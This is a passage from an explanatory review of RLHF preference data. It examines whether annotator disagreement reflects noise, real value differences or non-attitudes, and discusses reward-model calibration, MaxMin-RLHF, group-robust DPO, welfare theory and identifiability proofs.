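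### Reward models on contested pairs

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then tested whether reward models' scores show which pairs are contested. They trained Bradley-Terry models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an open language model, and tested them on 500 new pairs from each dataset. A reward model that had learned where people disagree should give the two responses in a contested pair similar scores. They measured this with the AUROC, the chance that a random contested pair has a smaller reward gap than a random pair on which annotators agree. Random guessing would give an AUROC of 0.5.

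The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49, and two much larger public reward models scored 0.49 and 0.40 on MultiPref. All were slightly worse than chance, even when training used every annotator's vote, not only the majority's. Language models acting as judges on MultiPref also made little distinction, naming a winner in 73.8% of contested pairs and 73.1% of agreed ones.

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, closely split votes should produce smaller reward gaps than near-unanimous ones, so this result wasn't inevitable. The models had apparently learned which features win on average but not which ones divide people. A better fit would solve only part of the problem, because the gap is zero both when a pair splits people evenly and when nobody cares which response is chosen.

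To separate those cases, Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a reward model that predicts a mean and a variance for each response. Its AUROC was 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, and it predicted annotators' choices as accurately as the ordinary model. The improvement is modest, but it suggests the text of a response contains some information about whether people will disagree over it.

### Evidence from other pools and other countries

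Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, compared MultiPref's experts with its crowdworkers. On 2,885 pairs, the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of those pairs. In the MT-Bench dataset, the benchmark's authors and a pool of recruited experts chose opposite winners on 8.5% of comparable items.

Errors could also produce a figure like this. Leaving ties aside, if all four annotators independently picked the better response 82% of the time, the two pools would reach opposite unanimous verdicts on about 9% of such pairs. Experts may also notice factual mistakes that crowdworkers miss, which is a difference in knowledge, not values. The two experts who labeled a pair gave different labels 50.1% of the time, so a great deal of the disagreement is between members of the same pool.

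Another of Jha's results is harder to explain as noise. If annotators were making errors about one shared value, they should disagree less when one response is clearly better. But the two pools' majority labels differed on 48.1% of pairs when the models that wrote the responses were close in quality, and on 51.4% when they were far apart. This is suggestive, although a model's overall quality is only a rough guide to the quality of any one response.

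Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, looked directly for differences in values. They surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. For each of 20 everyday prompts, participants chose among four responses. Three varied along a known dimension of human values, such as traditional versus secular. Two of these took opposite poles and the third balanced them. The fourth response was a language model's default answer.

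Preferences varied widely within every country. Most people's average choices were near the balanced point, with a substantial number in every direction from it, so the survey doesn't show two separate groups. Chance alone would produce some of this spread. If the prompts were evenly divided, each participant saw about seven for each of the two main dimensions. People who chose at random among the three varied responses would then have averages with a standard deviation of about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* provides some evidence against pure chance from PluriHarms, a dataset of judgments about harm. Most annotators' ratings in that dataset varied less within a theme than a random baseline for the same person.

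The survey is also evidence that annotators disagree about values, and not mainly about length and format. Zhang, Milli and colleagues gave the same prompts to 21 language models. The models' English responses leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression, and matched only 41% of people's preferences. In 60% to 80% of cases, none of four responses sampled from a model expressed traditional values, or values that emphasize economic and physical security.

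Ordinary preference datasets may understate how far people's values differ, because annotators can't disagree about options they never see. Suppose a user writes about struggling with a loss, and some people would prefer a response that draws on faith while others would prefer a secular one. If every response is secular, the annotators can only choose between lengths and tones. Asking a single model for four responses that "represent diverse values" raised the share of response sets with a traditional response from 15% to 60%.

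### What a single reward must get wrong

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, built a theory and a training method on the premise that groups have different preferences. They divide the population into groups, where group $u$ supplies a share $\eta(u)$ of the feedback and a fraction $p_u$ of its members prefer A to B. They measure the diversity between two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences, which for a single pair of responses is $|p_i - p_j|$. This distance is 1 for the two camps in the divided population and 0 for any two large groups drawn at random from the uniform one.

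This definition assumes that each person either prefers A or doesn't, so every split comes from differences between people. It doesn't allow for someone who picks A 60% of the time.

A single reward model fits the pooled preference $p^* = \sum_u \eta(u)\,p_u$. With two groups, the distance between this average and group $u$'s own preference is exactly

$$|p^* - p_u| = (1-\eta(u))\,|p_u - p_j|.$$

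In the divided population, the pooled value of 0.6 is 0.4 away from the larger group's preference and 0.6 away from the smaller group's. The smaller a group is, and the more unusual its preferences are, the worse the pooled model fits it.

Chakraborty and colleagues extend this to the policy. They define the alignment gap as the value that group $u$ loses, by its own reward and after the KL penalty, when it gets the pooled policy instead of one trained for that group alone. Their theorem states that

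$$\text{gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\tau^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-\eta(u))}{D^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon$ measures how far the group stands apart from the others, and with two groups it equals their diversity. The reward is a linear function of text features, $D$ limits the size of those features, $\lambda_\psi$ reflects how much the data vary in every direction, and $L_\pi$ is another constant from the proof. The proof sketch uses a squared distance between reward functions, which seems to give the square of $\epsilon(1-\eta(u))$. That bound would be weaker than the printed one, but the guaranteed gap would still be largest for a small, distinctive group.

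The theorem assumes unlimited data, linear rewards and a finite number of groups that each follow the Bradley-Terry model. It also assumes that one group stands further apart than the rest, so that $\epsilon$ is positive. In the uniform population, $\epsilon$ is zero and the bound is vacuous. The theorem shows what follows if preferences differ between groups, so it isn't evidence that they do.

Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result for training with a single reward. But the result compares the trained policy with one made for one group, and no shared policy can be ideal for two groups that want opposite answers. The MaxMin-RLHF policy also has an alignment gap. The theorem gives a reason to track groups separately but doesn't show how to choose between them.

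### From annotators to groups to a policy

MaxMin-RLHF first has to find the groups, since datasets rarely record them. Developers choose how many groups to look for and start with one reward model for each. An expectation-maximization algorithm then repeats two steps:

1. For each annotator, multiply the probabilities that a reward model gives to that person's recorded choices, and assign the person to the model with the highest product.
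2. Retrain each reward model on the choices of the annotators assigned to it.

Each annotator is assigned to the group whose reward model gives their choices the highest combined probability. If one model gives an annotator's two choices probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, the product is 0.56. If another gives them 0.3 and 0.6, the product is 0.18, so the annotator joins the first group. This method requires several choices from each person and a record of who made them. It also produces as many groups as developers ask for, even when the differences between annotators are pure noise.

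The second stage trains one policy for all the groups, using the worst-case objective from the first section with one reward function per group. In each round, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward under the current policy and takes a PPO step to improve that group's reward. The minimum is therefore over group averages, unlike the ensemble rule, which takes the lowest score for each response.

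### Tests with simulated groups

In the first experiment, GPT-2 wrote movie reviews for two simulated groups. The majority supplied 80% of the data and preferred positive reviews, as judged by a sentiment classifier. The minority supplied the other 20% and always preferred the shorter text. The policy trained on one pooled reward wrote very positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted, while the policy trained with MaxMin-RLHF wrote reviews that were both positive and short. However, these two groups hardly conflict. A short positive review satisfies both, because the majority was indifferent to length and the minority to sentiment.

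The second experiment used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, with GPT-4 simulating the annotators. Chakraborty and colleagues made three datasets, each with two groups of annotators, and wrote a different preference into GPT-4's instructions for each group. The clustering put every annotator in the right group after four rounds.

They also trained single reward models on mixtures with different proportions. When the groups were equal in size, the reward model predicted 66.8% of one group's choices and 70.4% of the other's. When one group was ten times the size of the other, it predicted 71.6% of the majority's choices but only 42.0% of the minority's, which is below the 50% expected by chance. The policies showed a similar pattern. The table gives the share of comparisons that each policy won against the original Tulu2-7B, as judged by GPT-4.

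| Dataset and group | MaxMin-RLHF | Single reward, groups 1:1 | Single reward, groups 10:1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1, majority | 57.5% | 56.0% | 55.1% |
| P1, minority | 60.0% | 52.0% | 45.1% |
| P2, majority | 54.5% | 53.7% | 54.0% |
| P2, minority | 56.0% | 54.0% | 46.0% |
| P3, majority | 57.8% | 55.9% | 56.0% |
| P3, minority | 55.6% | 52.6% | 45.0% |

MaxMin-RLHF improved the minority's result by 10 to 15 points over the single reward trained on groups at a ten-to-one ratio, without lowering the majority's result. But it appears to have learned from groups of equal size, so the 1:1 column is the fairer comparison. Against that column, the second group gained 8, 2 and 3 points. The evaluation used only 50 prompts, so the standard error of a win rate is about 7 points if each prompt counts once, although the direction is the same in all three datasets.

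The design also assumed preference pluralism, because the experimenters created the groups' different preferences by giving them different instructions, just as the ensemble experiments assumed one true reward by using a single gold model. The clustering worked when there were two clear groups and the algorithm was set to find two. This doesn't show whether human annotators form such groups, and the single-peaked survey results of Zhang, Milli and colleagues give some reason to doubt it.

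Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, retested MaxMin-RLHF on Qwen 2.5-7B with three reward models, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humor. With a KL penalty weight of 0.5, its lowest win rate against the original model was 46.1%, on helpfulness. An equal-weight combination of three separately trained models had a lowest win rate of 50.0%. Wang and colleagues' own method, which combines the probabilities of separately trained policies, did best, with a lowest win rate of 53.1%. It also uses a max-min objective, but first puts the rewards on a common scale so that the one with the lowest numbers doesn't dominate. The retest is therefore stronger evidence against how MaxMin-RLHF trains the policy than against its max-min objective.

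### When developers know the groups

Some datasets do record which group each person belongs to. For those, Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, skip both the clustering and the reward model. They start from direct preference optimization and minimize the loss of the group that the policy fits worst:

$$\min_\pi \max_g \; \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi, \mathcal{D}_g).$$

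The algorithm keeps a weight for each group. It raises the weights of groups with high losses, which gives their comparisons more influence on the policy.

The method also names the group in the prompt, so the policy can answer each group differently and no group has to accept a compromise. The maximum protects against a model that learns some groups' preferences less well than others'. But a high loss doesn't always mean a poor fit, because a group's loss also depends on how consistent its answers are. If a group's votes split 60–40 on every pair, its loss can't fall below about 0.67, while a unanimous group's loss can approach zero. Training may then concentrate on the noisiest group even if the policy already fits it as well as possible.

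Ramesh and colleagues tested the approach on real survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B. Compared with the same kind of training without group weights, their method lowered the loss and raised the accuracy for the worst-fitted country. They treated each country's most popular answer to a question as the preferred response, so the test captured disagreement between countries but not within them. They acknowledge that the max-min objective may be too conservative, and that it offers little advantage when groups are balanced and equally hard to learn.

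### Why favor the worst-off?

Even if every disagreement were a real difference, developers would still have to decide how to weigh the people who differ. Suppose that everyone in the divided population gets a value of 1 from the answer they prefer and 0 from the other, and ignore the KL penalty. A policy that answers A with probability $q$ is worth $q$ to the larger camp and $1-q$ to the smaller one. The average value is $0.4 + 0.2q$, which is highest when the policy always answers A. The value to the worse-off camp is highest at $q = 0.5$, and this would be true even if the camps were split 99 to 1.

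Choosing the minimum requires a further premise about fairness. Chakraborty and colleagues take theirs from the egalitarian rule in Amartya Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970), which ranks outcomes by the welfare of whoever is worst off. The best-known argument for such a rule comes from John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). Rawls imagines people choosing the principles of their society without knowing their own place in it, their talents or their idea of a good life. He argues that they would protect the worst position because any of them might end up in it. They would accept inequalities only if these benefited the least advantaged.

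Rawls argues that such caution makes sense for certain choices, where people have no reliable way to estimate the probabilities, care little about gains above the guaranteed minimum, and face alternatives with outcomes they could hardly accept. His principle also concerns a society's basic institutions and how they distribute goods such as income and opportunity, with equal basic liberties taking priority. Disagreements about the length of an answer meet few of these conditions. Developers can often estimate how large each group is, and an overly long answer is not a disaster for anyone. The argument applies better to disputes about safety, where a wrong answer could seriously harm some people.

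John Harsanyi used a similar thought experiment to reach the opposite conclusion. In a 1955 paper on welfare and interpersonal comparisons, he argued that an impartial person should choose as if they had an equal chance of being anyone in society. If that person is rational in the standard sense of maximizing expected utility, they will choose the outcome with the highest average utility. Harsanyi also proved, without relying on the thought experiment, that social welfare must be a weighted sum of individual utilities if individuals and society both satisfy the axioms of expected utility and society is indifferent whenever every individual is. Equal weights require also assuming that people count equally and that their utilities are comparable.

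In a 1975 reply to Rawls, Harsanyi described a doctor with enough penicillin for only one of two patients with pneumonia. One is otherwise healthy, and the other has terminal cancer and would gain only a few months. Rawls's criterion of protecting the worst-off means treating the second patient, which Harsanyi thought plainly wrong. Rawls had written the year before that he did not mean his criterion for small-scale cases such as how a doctor treats patients. If that is right, developers can't apply the criterion to training a language model unless they argue that a widely used model is more like a basic institution than like a doctor's decision.

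Sen's book helps show what we need to know to apply each rule. Protecting the worst-off requires knowing who is worse off than whom, while maximizing a sum requires comparing the size of one person's gain with that of another's loss. Sen also discusses a refinement of the egalitarian rule that compares the second-worst-off when the worst-off fare equally well, so that improvements for everyone else still count.

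Rejecting max-min doesn't justify standard RLHF, because pooling votes isn't the same as averaging utilities. Suppose 60% of people gain 1 from answer A and nothing from B, while the other 40% gain 3 from B and nothing from A. Always answering A yields an average utility of 0.6, and always answering B yields 1.2, so B is better under Harsanyi's rule. A reward model trained on the votes still scores A higher, because each group always votes for the answer it prefers and the votes don't record how much each group gains.

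MaxMin-RLHF also departs from the egalitarian rule. It protects the worst-off group, but it pools members' votes to compute each group's reward. So a person whose preferences differ from their own group's can fare worse than anyone in the group the method protects.

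## The case that some answers express no stable preference

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that some answers are non-attitudes. An annotator with no preference still has to give an answer, and the dataset doesn't distinguish it from any other. This challenges both the estimation-noise and preference-pluralism explanations, which assume that every annotator has a preference to report.

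Answers that express no stable preference can produce the same 60–40 split as the uniform and divided populations. Suppose one person in five always picks A, while the other four have no preference and choose at random. A gets 60% of the votes. The reward model learns the usual gap of 0.41, which favors the right response but understates how strongly the people with a preference prefer A. Suppose instead that one person in ten always picks B, while the other nine have no preference and pick whichever response they see first. If the interface shows A first two-thirds of the time, A again gets 60% of the votes, although everyone who has a preference prefers B.

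### Origins in survey research

The idea of a non-attitude comes from the political scientist Philip Converse. In a 1964 essay on belief systems in mass publics, he compared the answers the same Americans gave to political questions in repeated interviews between 1956 and 1960. On several issues the answers correlated so weakly that he concluded many respondents had no opinion and were answering more or less at random. Ghafouri and colleagues cite later work by Jon Krosnick, who found that people with no opinion still answer to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and that offering a "don't know" option changes the results greatly.

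Christopher Achen disputed Converse's conclusion in a 1975 reanalysis. He argued that vague questions caused most of the instability in people's answers and that their underlying opinions were fairly stable. An annotator's inconsistent answers can likewise come from having no opinion or from a poor measurement of a real one.

The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in *The Construction of Preference* (1995) that people often form a preference only when asked for it, using whatever considerations come to mind. In experiments that he and Sarah Lichtenstein published in 1971, people would choose one bet over another and then put a higher price on the bet they had turned down. These reversals were systematic because choosing and pricing drew attention to different features of the bets.

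### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues combine these ideas into four categories and propose a different treatment for each.

| Category | What lies behind the answer | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference; the person answers because the task requires it | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A judgment formed on the spot, which another context could change | Ask the question better and interpret the answer with caution |
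| Measurement artifact | A failure of the task or of attention, such as misunderstanding the scale | Fix the task or screen the annotators |
| Genuine preference | A real attitude, which may not be firm yet | Train on it, using pluralistic methods where people differ |

One objection is that standard models of noisy choice already cover all four. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth training on. But someone with no preference who tends to pick the first response could also pick A 75% of the time, and a standard model would treat the two people alike.

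### Similar prompts, different scores

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent answers in two public datasets. In the first, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), 1,500 people talked with 21 language models. They wrote their own prompts and rated the responses on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect," which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100. In the second, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people in the United States rated the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

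Neither PRISM nor PluriHarms was designed to repeat questions to the same person, so Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to find similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, and found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (20%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

Many of these pairs aren't contradictions. In PRISM, only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs involved identical responses. In the other 71, the person scored two different responses, usually to the same prompt. The 673 PluriHarms observations come from seven pairs of prompts, and in four of those pairs Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt more harmful than the other. In about 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" observations, the person agreed with them and scored that prompt more than 15 points higher.

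The paper also gives the median annotator's rate, which is 56.4% in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms. The median counts everyone equally, so it can differ from the pooled rate, which gives more weight to people with more pairs. In PRISM, however, the gap seems to arise mainly because the two figures describe different sets of pairs. The paper's robustness checks use a much wider pool of 43,933 PRISM pairs, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. That pool covers 1,396 people, whereas 683 pairs could cover at most 683. The wider PluriHarms pool has 30 pairs per person, so someone with 11 inconsistent pairs would have a rate of 36.7%, whereas someone with seven pairs could not have a rate between 29% and 43%.

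The wider PRISM pool probably consists mostly of pairs of different responses to the same prompt. The released data repeat each prompt alongside every response to it, and the 8,011 opening prompts received nearly four responses each, enough for about 42,000 pairs. Annotators who score two of those responses 15 points apart are doing what the task asks, so the 56.4% doesn't show that a typical annotator contradicts themselves more than half the time.

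### The same response rated twice

A stricter test kept only PRISM pairs in which the prompt, the response and the model were all the same. This left 44 pairs, with scores that differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues read each one and assigned it to a category:

- **Non-attitudes (25 pairs).** One person gave the same polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another scored an accurate answer about burying a geocache 89 and 15.
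- **Constructed preferences (14).** A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 from the same person, who may have seen it as balanced one time and evasive the other.
- **Measurement artifacts (4).** A model merely repeated the user's question, and the person scored this 47 and 1.
- **Genuine but unsettled preferences (1).** A model agreed with a political statement about insurrection, and the person scored this 63 and 85.

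Non-attitudes make up 57% of these 44 pairs, but the researchers selected all the pairs because their scores differed. The figure therefore doesn't measure how common non-attitudes are among annotations in general, as Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge. To estimate that, they would need to know how many identical pairs received similar scores. The sample may also contain fewer than 44 independent cases, since three scores for one greeting make three pairs.

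The classification also depends heavily on judgment. Ghafouri and colleagues classified all 18 pairs involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges as non-attitudes, but none of the 18 involving opinions, values or creative tasks. They had used the type of content to decide on the category, so a strong association between the two was almost inevitable, though they take it as a sign that the categories are meaningful.

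PRISM's design may also explain some of the shifts. In the opening turn, participants rated up to four responses from different models together. If participants used the slider to compare those responses, the same greeting could score 100 next to three worse replies and 50 next to three better ones.

In later turns, participants saw two responses from the model they had rated highest. A model can generate the same short response twice, so some of the 44 pairs were probably identical responses shown side by side. In one pair, the model repeated back a person's message, "You can clearly see he is confused and befuddled", and the person scored the two copies 91 and 50. Few people would send that message to the same chatbot twice, so the copies probably appeared together. Someone else thanked a model for investment advice and scored two identical replies 100 and 50.

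Kirk and colleagues report a spike in scores at 50, which they attribute to participants not moving the slider. These two people may have rated one copy and ignored the other. That would be a measurement artifact, and the remedy would be to change the interface rather than discard their ratings as non-attitudes. But an untouched slider can't explain the scores of 89 and 15 for the geocache answer.

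### Reworded requests

The PluriHarms analysis tests whether wording changes people's judgments. Ghafouri and colleagues considered three of the seven pairs of prompts equivalent. People scored the two versions within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. In the most extreme case, one person gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor.

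Those two requests may not be equivalent. One asks how to override the reactor's controls while ignoring alarms, and the other asks for a plan to maximize power output while suppressing automatic shutdown. Their average scores were 79.6 and 64.7. Either many people saw a real difference in danger, or the wording shifted many of their ratings in the same direction. A real difference is plausible because Li and colleagues had a language model write 11 versions of each starting prompt, ranging from harmless to clearly harmful, and kept at most two. Similar prompts in PluriHarms may therefore differ in harm by design.

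A pair about reverse-engineering an app to find weaknesses provides better evidence. One version mentions a security researcher, and in the other the user says they are studying penetration testing. The average scores were almost the same (48.2 and 49.3), yet 22% of people scored the two versions more than 30 points apart. Some people scored the first version higher and others the second, which is hard to explain by a difference in harm that everyone could see.

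Ghafouri and colleagues considered one prompt worse than the other in four of their pairs. In 7.9% of cases, people scored the worse prompt more than 15 points lower. One person gave 100 to a request for a description of children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. They interpret such reversals as non-attitudes, meaning answers that express no stable preference, but acknowledge that some people may simply have unusual values. The reversals also depend on the judgment of a single researcher, who decided which prompt in each pair was worse.

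### Harm verdicts that flip

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of the PluriHarms prompts. This result uses a different measure of inconsistency. They sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or child harm, and calculate a ratio for each person $a$ and theme $t$:

$$\text{ratio}_{a,t} = \frac{\text{variance of } a\text{'s ratings within } t}{\text{expected variance of random sets of } a\text{'s ratings}}.$$

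A ratio near 1 means a person's ratings vary as much within the theme as they would across randomly chosen prompts. The measure doesn't use repeated prompts, and the prompts within a theme differ in how harmful they are, so someone who notices the differences can have a higher ratio than someone who scores them all alike.

To measure the effect on verdicts, Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five people for each prompt and took the majority view, with 50 as the cutoff for harmful. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the half of annotators with lower ratios changed the verdict on 17 of the 150 prompts, and drawing only from the half with higher ratios changed it on 11. Removing the inconsistent half therefore changes 11.3% of verdicts. The 18.6% figure seems to combine both counts, since 28 of 150 is 18.7%. Even 11.3% may not carry over to other datasets, because Li and colleagues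 deliberately chose mostly borderline prompts.

Annotators with lower ratios also gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average, and the correlation between the ratio and the mean harm rating was −0.65. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency makes harm judgments more permissive overall, rather than adding random noise that averages out.

The scale's upper limit could explain part of this link. Suppose two people would never change an answer. The lenient one scores three mild prompts 0, 20 and 40, and three severe ones 60, 80 and 100. The strict one would score every prompt 40 points higher but can't go above 100, so their scores are 40, 60 and 80 for the mild prompts and 100 for all the severe ones. On the severe theme, the lenient person's ratio is 0.29 and the strict person's is 0, so the strict person looks more consistent only because their scores are capped at 100.

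The ceiling can also have the opposite effect. It reduces the overall variance of the strict person's ratings, which raises that person's ratio on the mild theme to 0.63, while the lenient person's stays at 0.29. So the share of the −0.65 that the ceiling explains depends on the mix of themes. In the paper's statistical model, differences between themes account for more than four times as much of the variance in the ratio as differences between annotators.

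### What annotators mean by "helpful"

The badly worded tasks described earlier don't always make annotators inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. Suppose a user writes that they have just lost their job, and one response lists the benefits they can claim while the other offers comfort. An annotator who looks for information will always pick the list, and one who looks for support will always pick the comfort. They behave like members of the divided population, even if they agree about which response is more informative and which is more comforting.

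Psychologists call this a failure of measurement invariance, meaning that one question measures different things in different people. Repeating the question can't reveal it, because each annotator gives the same answer again. Researchers can instead ask annotators how they understood the question. They can also test for differential item functioning, which occurs when people from different groups give similar answers to related questions but different answers to this one.

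More specific questions would help identify the cause. If the two annotators agree on which response is more informative and which one the user should get, they disagreed only because they read the word "helpful" differently. If they still disagree about which one the user should get, they may want different things, and personalization may make sense. The two causes can overlap, since someone who values comfort may be more likely to read "helpful" as "comforting." Kirk and colleagues deliberately gave PRISM participants no definition of a good response, so differences in their scores can reflect either cause.

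### How often people agree with themselves

Researchers rarely check whether annotators give the same answer when asked the same question again. *Data Annotation as Measurement* cites a finding that only 56 of more than 80,000 papers in the ACL Anthology, an archive of research on language technology, report doing so.

In the few results available, how consistently people repeat their judgments varies with the task. In *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024), one person sorted news articles by topic twice, and the two sets of labels had a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.80, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were. When they saw the same pair again much later, in reverse order, their ratings changed by an average of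 only 0.21 to 0.33 points on a five-point scale. Preferences look less stable, since people in the chatbot memory study described earlier repeated their choice after three days in only 68% of cases.

Some judgments can be more stable than others, even within one task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), an expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labeled each segment's role, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but gave the segments different labels. These studies use different measures, and two of them followed only one person, so they can't establish a typical rate of self-agreement. They do suggest that stability depends on what the annotator has to judge.

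Repeating items lengthens the task, which makes carelessness and fatigue worse, according to *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020). Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 others in between, and estimate that this would add 5% to 10% to the work. High self-agreement wouldn't prove that someone has a preference, though, because a person who doesn't care which response wins would still agree with themselves perfectly if they always picked the longer one.

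PluriHarms also provides evidence that many answers reflect something stable about the person. Li and colleagues gave 100 of a person's harm ratings to GPT-4.1, a language model, and had it predict the person's other 50. Its average error was about 20 points on the 100-point scale, compared with 25 when it saw the average ratings of all annotators instead. A person's own ratings wouldn't have helped if they were mostly random. Some of the improvement may come from learning whether the person tends to give high or low scores, which is a stable habit but not necessarily a value.

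## Whether preference data can separate noise from difference

Standard training produces the same reward gap for the uniform population and the divided one, so a developer who wants to treat them differently first has to find out which one supplied the votes. The usual data can't show this, however many votes it includes, because each person votes only once on any given pair. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would settle its value, because no other value would produce the same data. Single votes identify the overall share of votes for A, but not how much people differ from one another.

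### One vote and two votes

Let $P$ be the probability that a particular person picks A. If each person votes only once, the distribution of votes depends only on the average of $P$, $\mathbb{E}[P]$, which is 0.6 in both populations.

Suppose each person votes twice on the same pair, and the two votes are independent given $P$. The chance of two votes for A is $\mathbb{E}[P^2]$, and the chance of two for B is $\mathbb{E}[(1-P)^2]$.

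| Two votes by one person | Uniform population | Divided population |
|---|---|---|
| A both times | 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% | 60% |
| B both times | 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% | 40% |
| One of each | 48% | 0% |
| Same answer twice | 52% | 100% |

The variance of $P$ measures how much people differ. It equals $\mathbb{E}[P^2] - \mathbb{E}[P]^2$, which is $0.36 - 0.36 = 0$ in the uniform population and $0.6 - 0.36 = 0.24$ in the divided one. A variance of 0.24 is the largest possible when the average is 0.6.

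The same figure follows from two agreement rates. Let $s$ be how often people agree with themselves and $c$ how often two different people agree. Then

$$s = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[P] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[P^2], \qquad c = 1 - 2\,\mathbb{E}[P] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[P]^2, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(P) = \frac{s-c}{2}.$$

If people agree with their own earlier choices no more often than with other people's, their preferences don't differ in any lasting way. Both rates have to be measured on the same pairs of options, so the 68% self-agreement in the chatbot memory study isn't enough to tell how much its participants differed.

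Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove more generally that anonymous votes determine the average preference on a question but are consistent with a range of values for persistent disagreement. Repeated votes by the same annotator determine which value is correct, because the covariance between a person's two votes measures persistent disagreement directly.

Real annotators probably fall between the two example populations. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* found that inconsistency in the PluriHarms ratings varied continuously from person to person, with no separate clusters of good and bad annotators. If half of all people pick A 80% of the time and the other half pick it 40% of the time, the average probability of picking A is still 0.6, its variance across people is 0.04, and people agree with themselves 60% of the time. Distinguishing that from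 the 52% expected if everyone picked A 60% of the time takes a fair amount of data. With 100 people voting twice, the standard error of the self-agreement rate is about 5 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 600 people.

Some populations also can't be told apart from two votes per person. In an example from the previous section, one person in five always picks A and the other four have no preference and choose at random. That population gives two votes for A 40% of the time, two for B 20% and one of each 40%, the same split as the population whose members choose A either 80% or 40% of the time. A third vote would separate them only slightly, since the chance of three votes for A is 30% in the first population and 28.8% in the second.

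Letting people decline to choose is more direct. Saravanan and colleagues include a third unknown, the share of answers in which people pick A or B only because they have to choose, and prove that an option to abstain identifies it. Repeats and abstentions together identify all three unknowns. The researchers tested the theory only on synthetic data that matched its assumptions, so their work doesn't show that annotators without a preference would abstain.

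### What anonymous votes leave open

Knowing how often people choose A isn't enough to tell how much they value it. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) sorts people into types, each with its own reward function. Its Proposition 5.1 establishes that if there are at least two responses and two types, and choice probabilities vary continuously with the reward gap, anonymous comparisons can't rank responses by the average reward across all types.

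Suppose 70% of people have a reward gap of 1 in favor of A and 30% have a gap of 3 in favor of B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first group picks A 73.1% of the time and the second group picks it 4.7% of the time, so A gets 52.6% of the votes. But the average gap is $0.7 \times 1 - 0.3 \times 3 = -0.2$, which favors B. A would also get 52.6% of the votes in a population where everyone has a gap of 0.10 in its favor. Collecting one vote per person therefore cannot distinguish the two populations, however many people vote, even though their average gaps favor different options.

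In the most general of their three proofs, Shirali and colleagues take any population, multiply everyone's reward gaps by a large number $\gamma$, and add indifferent people until the original ones make up only $1/\gamma$ of the total. The average reward stays the same, but nearly all the votes are now coin tosses. Suppose everyone originally had a gap of 0.5 in favor of A, and $\gamma$ is 1,000. One person in a thousand now always picks A, and A's share of the vote is 50.05%. Had the original gap favored B, A's share would be 49.95%. As $\gamma$ grows, both shares approach 50%, while the averages stay at 0.5 and −0.5. An algorithm that needed only a fixed number of votes would have to infer opposite rankings from practically identical data.

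The paper credits earlier versions of this result. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved it for two responses and two types of people who always pick the response they prefer, and Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang extended it to the Bradley-Terry model.

In Proposition 5.2, Shirali and colleagues show that no M-estimator can recover the variance of the reward gap across people from anonymous comparisons. An M-estimator picks the value that minimizes a sum of losses, one for each data point, and maximum likelihood is the most familiar example. When each data point is one anonymous vote, the average loss over many votes depends on people's preferences only through the pooled probability of choosing A. Two populations with the same pooled probability therefore produce the same estimate, whatever the loss function.

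In one of their constructions, half of the people pick A with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} + t$ and the other half with probability $\tfrac{2}{3} - t$, so the pooled probability is two-thirds for every $t$. At $t = 0$ everyone has a reward gap of 0.69. At $t = 0.3$ the two halves have gaps of 3.37 and −0.55, so the average gap roughly doubles to 1.41 and the variance rises from 0 to 3.8, with no change in the pooled votes.

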